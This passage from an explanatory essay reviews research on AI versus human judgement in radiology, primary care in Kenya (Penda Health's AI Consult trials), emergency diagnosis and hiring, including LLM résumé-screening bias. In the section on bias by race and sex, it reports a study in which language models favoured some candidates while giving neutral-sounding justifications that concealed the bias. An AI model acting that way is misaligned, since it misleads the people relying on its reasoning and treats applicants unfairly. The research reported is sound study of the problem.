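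The studies also made different comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a radiologist did better with the AI than without it, while the Swedish trial tested whether one radiologist with the AI, and sometimes two, could do as well as two without it. The AI could meet the Swedish trial's standard by replacing the second radiologist well enough in easy cases. Chan and colleagues' simulation suggests why it might do even better. A second reader's value depends on making different errors from the first, and software's errors may differ from a radiologist's more than another radiologist's would.

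But the radiologists in the AI group also had the AI's help in detecting cancers, a kind of help that rarely improved the reading of chest X-rays. It may work better in mammography because readers are looking for one uncommon disease, and looking again at a suspicious examination is easier than revising a probability. The trial can't confirm this, because it changed both the number of readers and the information they had. A third group with the AI's help but two radiologists for every woman would separate the effects.

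Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, has since written an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol, summarised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). It calls for separate roles for radiologists and AI instead of constant assistance. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* describes two of their proposals. In one, AI assembles the relevant history from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. In the other, the radiologist records the findings and AI turns them into a concise summary. Both keep the AI's opinion of the image out of the radiologist's first reading, which should reduce double counting.

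### Whether doctors lose skill

Using one radiologist instead of two depends on that radiologist staying good at the job. Chan and colleagues found that more skilled radiologists tended to be older, to read more chest X-rays as a share of their work, and to spend longer on each report. The rank of their medical school made little difference. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that skill comes from practice and effort. AI can reduce practice by taking over readings. It can also reduce effort, as in the fact-checking experiment, where people tried less hard when the AI's prediction looked confident.

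The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which doctors using AI found more polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* measured how doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. Before the introduction, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4%.

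A fall of that size within months would be worrying, but the study compared two periods and did not randomise doctors or patients. A change in the mix of patients, or in which of them were examined with AI, could explain some of the fall. The figure also comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor has to search live video, so it can't be applied to mammography or chest X-rays.

The Swedish trial counted cancers but did not test whether its radiologists could still read examinations as well without AI. Hospitals could test this by regularly giving each radiologist some examinations to read without AI and tracking their miss rates over the years, much as Chan and colleagues did with the veterans' records.

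## A language model that checks clinicians' work in Kenya

Penda Health, a private company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, audits clinicians' work during the visit. Unlike audits of old hospital records, this can help the patient being treated. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and warns the clinician if the model finds a likely mistake. The clinician then decides what to do.

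Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. They diagnose and prescribe on their own, often without a senior colleague to ask.

### From a button to an automatic check

In the first version, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button when they wanted advice. Within eight months they were using it in 47% of visits. Staff told Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, 2026) that some clinicians used it only for complex or unclear cases. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because a clinician who is confident and wrong won't ask for help. Staff also complained that some advice didn't match Kenyan guidelines or recommended drugs they couldn't get.

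A panel of Kenyan doctors later reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that the panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice, so their checking seemed to filter out good advice more often than bad. The comparison may exaggerate the problem. The researchers re-examined the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who continued that treatment could appear to be following harmful advice.

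The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit automatically. It runs whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of the main parts of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

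In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, 2026), a clinical officer describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought it was a cold, but the tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

The timing of the check matters. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The threshold for a red alert also matters, because clinicians start to ignore alerts that appear too often.

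Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their heart attack model on test results from the hospital they studied. AI Consult instead uses OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and examples of each colour of alert. An alert is therefore more like a colleague's opinion of the notes than a measured risk, and researchers need separate evidence that the alerts are right.

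### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study of the automatic version. Penda and OpenAI ran the study. OpenAI paid for it, selected the doctors who graded the visits and took part in the analysis. Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits.

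A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to one fewer for every 14 visits, which implies that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool.

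Two doctors grading the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error. Their disagreement can't easily explain the difference between the groups, since the graders didn't know which group a visit came from. A bigger concern is that they saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it, and the same decision may look better when it is well documented.

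The software also recorded the alerts it would have shown to clinicians without the tool. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts often did nothing about them. Penda then coached these clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the other group's share stayed at about 40%.

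Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. This result is more encouraging than the Polish colonoscopy study, which suggested that doctors might lose skill when they use AI. But these clinicians still had the tool, so the study doesn't show how well they would work without it.

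Penda's safety reports from the study include two patients whose deaths might have been prevented by acting on red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have the tool. The other was an infant with low oxygen. That clinician had the tool, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

### The randomised trial

The first study found fewer errors in the notes but no significant difference in how patients felt eight days later, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported a more rigorous trial of whether the tool improved patients' health. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool,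 but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors who didn't know the patient's group judged each reported event.

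| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 for treatment failure. A ratio below 1 means fewer failures with the tool, but the margin of error runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have had no effect. The plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

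The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, and it was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting one would take about 139,000 patients. Many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even a real improvement in care may change few outcomes within two weeks.

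Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. But the trial found no difference in several specific practices, including the correct use of antibiotics for fever and the treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved a few hundred patients or fewer, so they could have missed an improvement.

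### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds ratio suggests fewer failures. News coverage can therefore give opposite impressions. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* compared 2.2% with 2.0%.

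The likely explanation is that the two groups of clinicians saw their patients in different places. At the Zimmerman clinic, those with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic where failure is common | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
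| Clinic where failure is rare | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

In each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower with the tool. The overall rate is higher with the tool only because clinicians who had it saw most of their patients in clinics where failure is common. Adjusting for the clinic largely removes this distortion by comparing patients who went to the same clinic.

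Agweyu and colleagues don't give failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is an inference. Their estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because each clinic had few failures and the statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The trial's expert panel, six Kenyan family physicians, also reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts.

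| Question | Experts' answers, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Was the model's advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 494, mostly 424, neutral 40, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 31, unsafe and inappropriate 11 |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully 195, partly 573, not at all 232 |
| Was the clinician's response justified? | Yes 284, no 716 |

The experts considered about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of it fully and ignored 23.2%. The experts found 716 of the clinicians' responses (71.6%) unjustified. At most 232 of these ignored the advice, so in at least 484 the clinician had followed some or all of it. Since nearly all the advice was sound, clinicians' usual fault was probably following only part of it, for example changing a drug but not ordering a missing test.

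When a red alert appeared, the model was usually right, but the clinician's response usually fell short of what the experts wanted. This is evidence that people with the final say don't reliably accept a machine's good advice and reject only the bad. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city also did worse than the risk score they could override, and radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight.

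However, the experts were judging written records, and the clinician had met the patient. A clinician might have known that the patient couldn't afford a test and not written it down. The model can also misread what is in the notes. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that prescribing an injection triggered red alerts even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. The experts also saw the model's advice when they judged the response, which could have made departures from that advice look worse.

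The review covers only red alerts, so it can't show how often the model gave a green tick to a mistake, or how often clinicians noticed something the model had missed. Having clinicians check the advice also has some value, because the experts rated 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians required to obey every red alert would have followed those too.

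It is also unclear how much the unjustified responses affected patients. The trial found no measurable change in outcomes, and its clinicians were free to ignore the alerts. Full compliance might have prevented some treatment failures, or most of the problems that triggered the alerts might have made little difference within 14 days.

### Newer models

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026, provides some of the best evidence on how well language models diagnose real patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department. Two experienced doctors and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, listed possible diagnoses at three stages of each patient's care, using only the text in the medical record. Two other doctors graded the lists and could rarely tell whether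 a person or a model had written them.

| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages. The doctors and the models worked from the same information, as Meehl's rule for a fair comparison requires, but this meant the doctors could not examine the patient. The comparison involved only two doctors and one hospital. Emergency staff also have to decide who needs help first and whom to admit, often before they have a diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say trials in real care are urgently needed.

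Their other experiments tested an earlier version, o1-preview, on written cases and compared its results with those from previous studies. On six diagnostic cases, the older model GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% for doctors with only conventional resources. As at Penda, the clinicians seem to have left much of the model's useful advice unused.

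Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) that the most obvious use for the technology is to identify doctors' errors before they happen, which AI Consult tries to do. Newer models have since far surpassed GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1. They would probably give unsafe advice less often and find more of the clinicians' mistakes, but the benefit would still depend on how clinicians respond. In Penda's first study, the tool reduced treatment errors by a statistically insignificant 4% in the first month. With the same model, the reduction reached 13% after Penda had fixed technical problems and begun coaching its clinicians.

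## Résumé screening by recruiters and by algorithms

Hiring has its own selective labels problem, because a firm never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in an interview. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at one Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire.

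The recruiters never met the applicants, and the firm's software reduced each application to a standard set of fields. The recruiters therefore had much less private information than a judge or a doctor, though they saw some details the data left out, such as a university's name rather than just its rank.

### Picking the best prediction or adding a bonus

The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms. The conventional one is a LASSO model trained on the applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017. It predicts each applicant's chance of receiving and accepting an offer if interviewed, and selects those with the highest chances. Computer scientists call this exploitation, because it uses only what the firm already knows.

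Exploration means choosing some people partly to learn about them. The exploring algorithm starts from the same prediction and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B is larger when an applicant's recorded facts are unusual among past interviewees. If there were only one recorded fact, x, with an average of x̄ among past interviewees, it would be

B = |x − x̄| ÷ √Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²,

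where the sum runs over those interviewees. The multiplier 1.96 is the usual one for a 95% confidence interval, so the score is roughly the most optimistic estimate that the data allow.

Suppose that 100 of a firm's 2,000 past interviewees studied an unusual subject, and that two new applicants differ only in this.

| | Usual subject | Unusual subject |
|---|---|---|
| Past interviewees like this | 1,900 | 100 |
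| Predicted chance of being hired | 12% | 10% |
| Bonus | 1 point | 19 points |
| Score | 13 | 29 |

The ordinary algorithm would interview the first applicant, and the exploring one would interview the second. If the firm went on to interview 1,900 people of each kind, both bonuses would be about 3 points. The first applicant would then rank higher again, unless the extra interviews had raised the 10% estimate.

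### Whom each method selects

Li and colleagues ran both algorithms on applications from January 2018 to April 2019, selecting as many people as the recruiters had.

| | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired, among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.3% | 34% | |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

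An earlier version of the study put the last figure at 25%, the number Eastwood gives in *Exploration-based algorithms can improve hiring quality and diversity*.

The ordinary algorithm selects so few Black and Hispanic applicants because it favours people who resemble the firm's past hires, of whom under 5% were Black or Hispanic. It also rarely selects anyone else, so it gets few new results that could correct an estimate that is too low. The exploring algorithm gave Black and Hispanic applicants only slightly larger score bonuses on average, partly for race itself and partly for other uncommon facts in their records. But when a firm interviews one applicant in 20, small changes in score can greatly change who ranks at the top.

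Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm reduced the Black and Hispanic share to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and lowered the estimated hiring rate only slightly. The researchers also tried the ordinary algorithm with a racial quota for each batch of 100 applicants. Only about 10% of the people it selected would have been hired, probably because the quota forced the algorithm to fill places from each group even when a batch had few strong candidates from that group.

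### Applicants who never had an interview

The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates because many of the people they selected never had an interview. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

The first comparison covered only applicants who had been interviewed. A model of the recruiters ranked these applicants by how likely a recruiter was to select them. The recruiter model and the ordinary algorithm then each picked their top half. The firm had hired 7% of the applicants picked only by the recruiter model and 17% of those picked only by the algorithm. The exploring algorithm did about as well as the ordinary one. But as in the Pennsylvania parole study, this comparison can't show whether recruiters are good at rejecting hopeless applicants.

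The second method, which produced the 32% and 27% in the table, gives extra weight to interviewees of a kind that recruiters rarely chose. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain background, each of those interviewees counts as 20 applicants. This works only if recruiters didn't pick the best of the 20 using information missing from the data.

The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the third method tests that assumption by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. If recruiters could spot quality that the data miss, the few applicants who got past a strict recruiter should have done better in interviews than those who got past a lenient one, but they did not.

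Among applicants who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter happened to read their résumé, the firm hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring algorithm and 6.3% of those with low scores. That gap is within the margin of error and far smaller than the gap between 27% and 10%. The evidence that the algorithms rank applicants better than recruiters do is therefore stronger than the evidence that they would nearly triple the hiring rate.

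The real data also offer little evidence that the algorithm learned anything from exploration within 16 months. But in a simulation where Black applicants steadily became stronger until the firm would have hired all of them, the exploring algorithm detected the change much sooner than the ordinary one.

### Getting hired and doing the job well

The decision to hire is itself a human judgement. If the firm's interviewers favour a certain kind of person, an algorithm that predicts hiring will favour them too, and this will count as success in the audit. A recruiter might also pass over candidates who would probably be hired because he or she is looking for rarer ones who would be outstanding in the job.

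Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 hires and promotion records for 233. Hires whom the recruiter model ranked highly were less likely to get a top rating. Most of the eight relationships between the algorithms' scores and ratings or promotions were positive, but only two were clearly significant.

This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Everyone in the data had already got past a recruiter and the interviewers. Someone who got through with an unpromising résumé may have had other strengths, which could explain why the recruiters' less favoured candidates did better. Still, the results count somewhat against the idea that recruiters were passing over candidates who were likely to be hired in order to find better workers.

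### A field experiment with software engineers

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment that avoids much of the missing-data problem by giving interviews to people whom recruiters would have rejected. A large company trained an algorithm on the text of past résumés to predict which applicants for a software engineering job would get an offer. Over roughly a year, the algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. A random half of these 800 were guaranteed an interview, while recruiters screened the other half as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

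Recruiters selected about 50% of the second group on their own, and the guarantee raised the share interviewed by about 30 percentage points. (The remaining 20% withdrew.) With 400 people in each half, that is about 120 extra interviews. The effect on this group is

success rate of the extra interviews = difference in offers between the halves ÷ difference in interviews.

Of the candidates whom the algorithm approved but the recruiters did not, 37% passed their interviews, which led to about 44 extra offers. They were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both approved. They accepted about 87% of their offers and were less likely to have competing offers. Many lacked a referral or earlier experience, or had a degree from a less prestigious college.

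Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Unlike the main result in Li and colleagues' study, this result measures work on the job. But it measures productivity by lines of code added or deleted, which is crude even though colleagues reviewed the code. By the figures above, it is also based on only about 40 extra hires. The 2020 draft is unfinished, with placeholders where some comparisons should be.

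The recruiters' ratings added nothing to the algorithm's predictions of who would pass. Recruiters who knew that the algorithm had approved a candidate agreed with it 85% of the time, compared with 60% when they judged independently. Deferring to the algorithm would have helped in this experiment, but Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) warn in *No Thoughts Just AI* that biased AI recommendations limit the independence of people who screen résumés.

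### When noise helps an algorithm learn

The company's algorithm learned from recruiters' past decisions, so it is not obvious how it could beat the recruiters. Cowgill explains this with a model in which noise in recruiters' decisions, though a fault in the recruiters, helps the algorithm.

A recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate. The stronger type passes the interview with probability p₁ and the weaker type with probability p₀. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker type, but mood or other irrelevant influences lead to the stronger one being chosen a share q of the time, where q is less than half. The company's records count a candidate as a success only if the recruiter chose them *and* they passed. The algorithm therefore learns a success rate of q × p₁ for the stronger type and (1 − q) × p₀ for the weaker type, and from then on always picks the type with the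 higher rate. It picks the stronger type if

q > p₀ ÷ (p₀ + p₁).

In an invented example, p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 20%, so q has to be above 25%.

| Recruiter picks the stronger type | Recorded success, stronger type | Recorded success, weaker type | Interviews passed under the recruiter | Interviews passed under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 6% | 18% | 24% | 20% |
| 30% of the time | 18% | 14% | 32% | 60% |

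In the first row, the algorithm makes matters worse by turning the recruiter's bias into a fixed rule and removing the lucky exceptions. In the second row, the exceptions are common enough to show which type is better. The larger the gap between the types, the less noise the algorithm needs to detect it. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, concludes that the decisions of consistent experts may be poor training data.

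The theory assumes that recruiters' exceptions are random. If recruiters chose only the most impressive members of the stronger type, the algorithm would overrate the rest. The exact threshold also depends on counting everyone without an interview as a failure. Li and colleagues trained only on interviewees, so their ordinary algorithm would have compared 60% with 20% directly once it had seen enough people of each type. An exploration bonus provides those cases by design instead of relying on recruiters' inconsistency.

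Cowgill reports that, as the theory predicts, the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters rarely chose but judged inconsistently. However, the 2020 draft's section on the role of noise has a heading but no text.

### How accurately language models screen résumés

An employer can now use a general-purpose language model to screen résumés without training it on the firm's own records. This avoids copying the firm's past decisions, but the model is also not fitted to the firm's results.

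*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 186 job advertisements to generate pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications and some extra ones. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose the better candidate 96% of the time, but many models did worse, especially when the résumés were similar. Models also often picked one of two equally qualified candidates when they could have declined to choose. Real choices are harder, because one applicant may have more experience and the other a better degree.

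A résumé's wording can also affect screening decisions. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested small open-weight models and found that more accurate models were not necessarily more consistent in their decisions when only a résumé's presentation changed.

Comparing models with recruiters is less informative. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings of 736 real applicants correlated only weakly with recruiters' ratings. At the firm Li and colleagues studied, recruiters' preferences barely predicted who would be hired, so a model that disagrees with recruiters is not necessarily wrong. None of these tests includes job performance.

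### Bias by race and sex

In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large employers use, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) cite the case and test 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that are identical except that one has a typically Black name and the other a typically white name.

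The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, advanced white names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black names. That is slightly more than the 1.6-point gap within employers in a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to real firms. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Because the study tested only one model from 2023, it is better evidence about recent models than about a change between generations.

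Each model in that test saw a short profile and answered yes or no. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made the task more realistic by adding details such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the models were told not to discriminate. The models justified their decisions in neutral-sounding terms, so a recruiter who read their written reasoning would not have noticed the bias.

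Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. They located the patterns of activity that correspond to race and gender and set them to a neutral midpoint while the models ran. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, but it requires access to a model's internal workings, which employers don't have for most commercial models.

The direction of bias also depends on what the model is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. All five estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher on average for the male versions. Part of the gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act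 as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. An employer that checked only who gets an interview could miss a bias in pay.

Testing race and sex separately can also hide a bias. Keita and colleagues cite a study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), adding a name that signalled race or gender raised a résumé's score with some models and lowered it with others.

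## Managers who overrule a hiring test, and interviews run by AI

Résumé algorithms affect who gets an interview. Two other studies cover later stages of hiring, when a person decides with some help from a machine. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied managers who were free to ignore the results of a job test. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied recruiters who made decisions based on interviews conducted by an AI.

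### A test with three colours

Hoffman and colleagues published the final version of their study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. They had data from 15 firms, all hiring for the same low-skilled service job. They can't name the job, but they compare it to data entry, marking standardised tests and call-centre work. Each employee works alone on essentially one task.

The test was an online questionnaire about technical and cognitive skills, personality and workplace situations. The company that supplied it had looked for the answers that best predicted later performance. Its algorithm rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Firms encouraged their managers to take the colour into account but let them hire whomever they preferred. These managers were human resources staff, who generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

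The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare hires before and after while allowing for changes that affected every site. People hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to stay at least a year. Since managers were free to ignore the test, at least some of them must have used it well. But these firms had chosen to buy the test, and others might gain less from it.

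### Counting exceptions

An exception, in this study, is hiring a yellow applicant while turning away a green one, or hiring a red applicant while turning away a yellow or green one. For each manager and month, the exception rate is

[Y × g + R × (g + y)] ÷ the largest number of exceptions possible,

where Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants turned away. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. The manager has preferred one yellow applicant to two green ones, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made six, so the rate is 33%.

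The average exception rate was 22%. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people whose stays were about 6% shorter. The test also lengthened stays less at sites where managers made more exceptions. Based on the study's estimates, the increase was about 45% at a site one standard deviation below the average exception rate, 26% at an average site and 9% at a site one standard deviation above.

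### Better information or poor judgement

A manager who prefers a yellow applicant may have learned something in the interview that the test missed. Hoffman and colleagues separate this from bias with a model in which the manager's payoff from a hire is

(1 − k) × a + k × b.

Here a is the applicant's value to the firm, and b is anything else that appeals to the manager, such as a shared interest or a false impression of talent. The weight k measures the manager's bias, which in this model includes honest mistakes. The manager sees the test colour and forms an imperfect impression of a.

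If k is zero, the manager makes an exception only when that impression is strong enough to outweigh the colour. Managers with more accurate impressions will make more exceptions and better hires. A higher k also leads to more exceptions, but it makes the hires worse. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions hired people who stayed in the job for less time, so accurate impressions alone can't explain the exceptions.

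The managers may still have known something useful. Some of their exceptions may have been good, even if the bad ones outweighed them. The study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it doesn't show that banning exceptions would be best. A firm could instead cap the number of exceptions or restrict only the managers who make the most.

Selective labels are a problem here too, but some green applicants whom a manager passed over got a job at the same site in a later month. Hoffman and colleagues compared them with the people hired ahead of them. The green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones chosen over them, a difference that could be due to chance. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than red applicants hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer.

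This comparison probably makes the test look somewhat better than it is. The passed-over applicants who eventually got a job may have been better than those who never did. The firms' records also omit job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had declined would seem to have made an exception. The main result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where such mistaken exceptions are less likely.

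### What length of stay leaves out

Retention, meaning how long employees stay, matters a lot to these firms. Every firm paid for training that often took weeks, yet among workers who had already left, the median stay was 99 days, and one in six had gone within a month. Retention is also easy to measure for every hire. But someone may stay because they are good at the job or because nobody else will hire them, and a very capable employee may soon leave for something better.

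Measuring retention also favours the test over the managers, because the supplier advertised the test as a way to reduce turnover, while a manager may have been looking for something else. That would make retention a case of omitted payoffs. Hoffman and colleagues partly checked this with data on output per hour, such as calls handled or tests marked, for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Managers who made more exceptions hired slightly slower workers, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the data rule out any sizeable gain from exceptions. The test itself didn't detectably raise output either.

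Output per hour doesn't measure whether a caller got a useful answer or whether an employee was willing to cover unpopular shifts. A manager might also hire an applicant rated yellow who can start on Monday over one rated green who has to give a month's notice. If a vacancy is expensive, that could be sensible even if the yellow applicant leaves sooner.

The best argument for managers' discretion is that they know the team. A manager may know that a group already has enough people who like to take charge, or that two employees need a patient colleague. Such knowledge had little value at these firms, where employees worked alone and the managers didn't supervise them. The study is therefore strong evidence about a setting where managers had relatively little to add. Hoffman and colleagues warn against applying its results to skilled work, and point to evidence that managers' discretion over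 performance management was valuable in a high-skilled service profession.

### An AI that only conducts the interview

Jabarian and Henkel left the hiring decision with people and automated the interview. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 eligible applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two.

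The AI was a voice agent, which combines a language model with software that recognises and produces speech. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide of up to 14 topics and could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and test results before deciding whether to make an offer.

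| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82% | 82% |

The first three rows are shares of all applications in each group, and the differences between groups are highly significant. In relative terms, the AI group had 12% more offers, 18% more starts and 17% more people still employed after a month. Only 15% of the PSG recruiters surveyed had predicted more offers after AI interviews, and 61% had expected the interviews to be worse.

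The last row, calculated from the study's counts, shows that among people who started work, those the AI had interviewed stayed at the same rate as the others. If recruiters had simply lowered their standards for applicants the AI had interviewed, the extra hires should have been weaker, and more of them should have left. PSG therefore got more employees from the same number of applicants with no visible loss of quality. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage in retention among people who had accepted an offer and started work, but in the 2025 version of the study that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer. The advantage arises because more of the people the AI had interviewed turned up for work.

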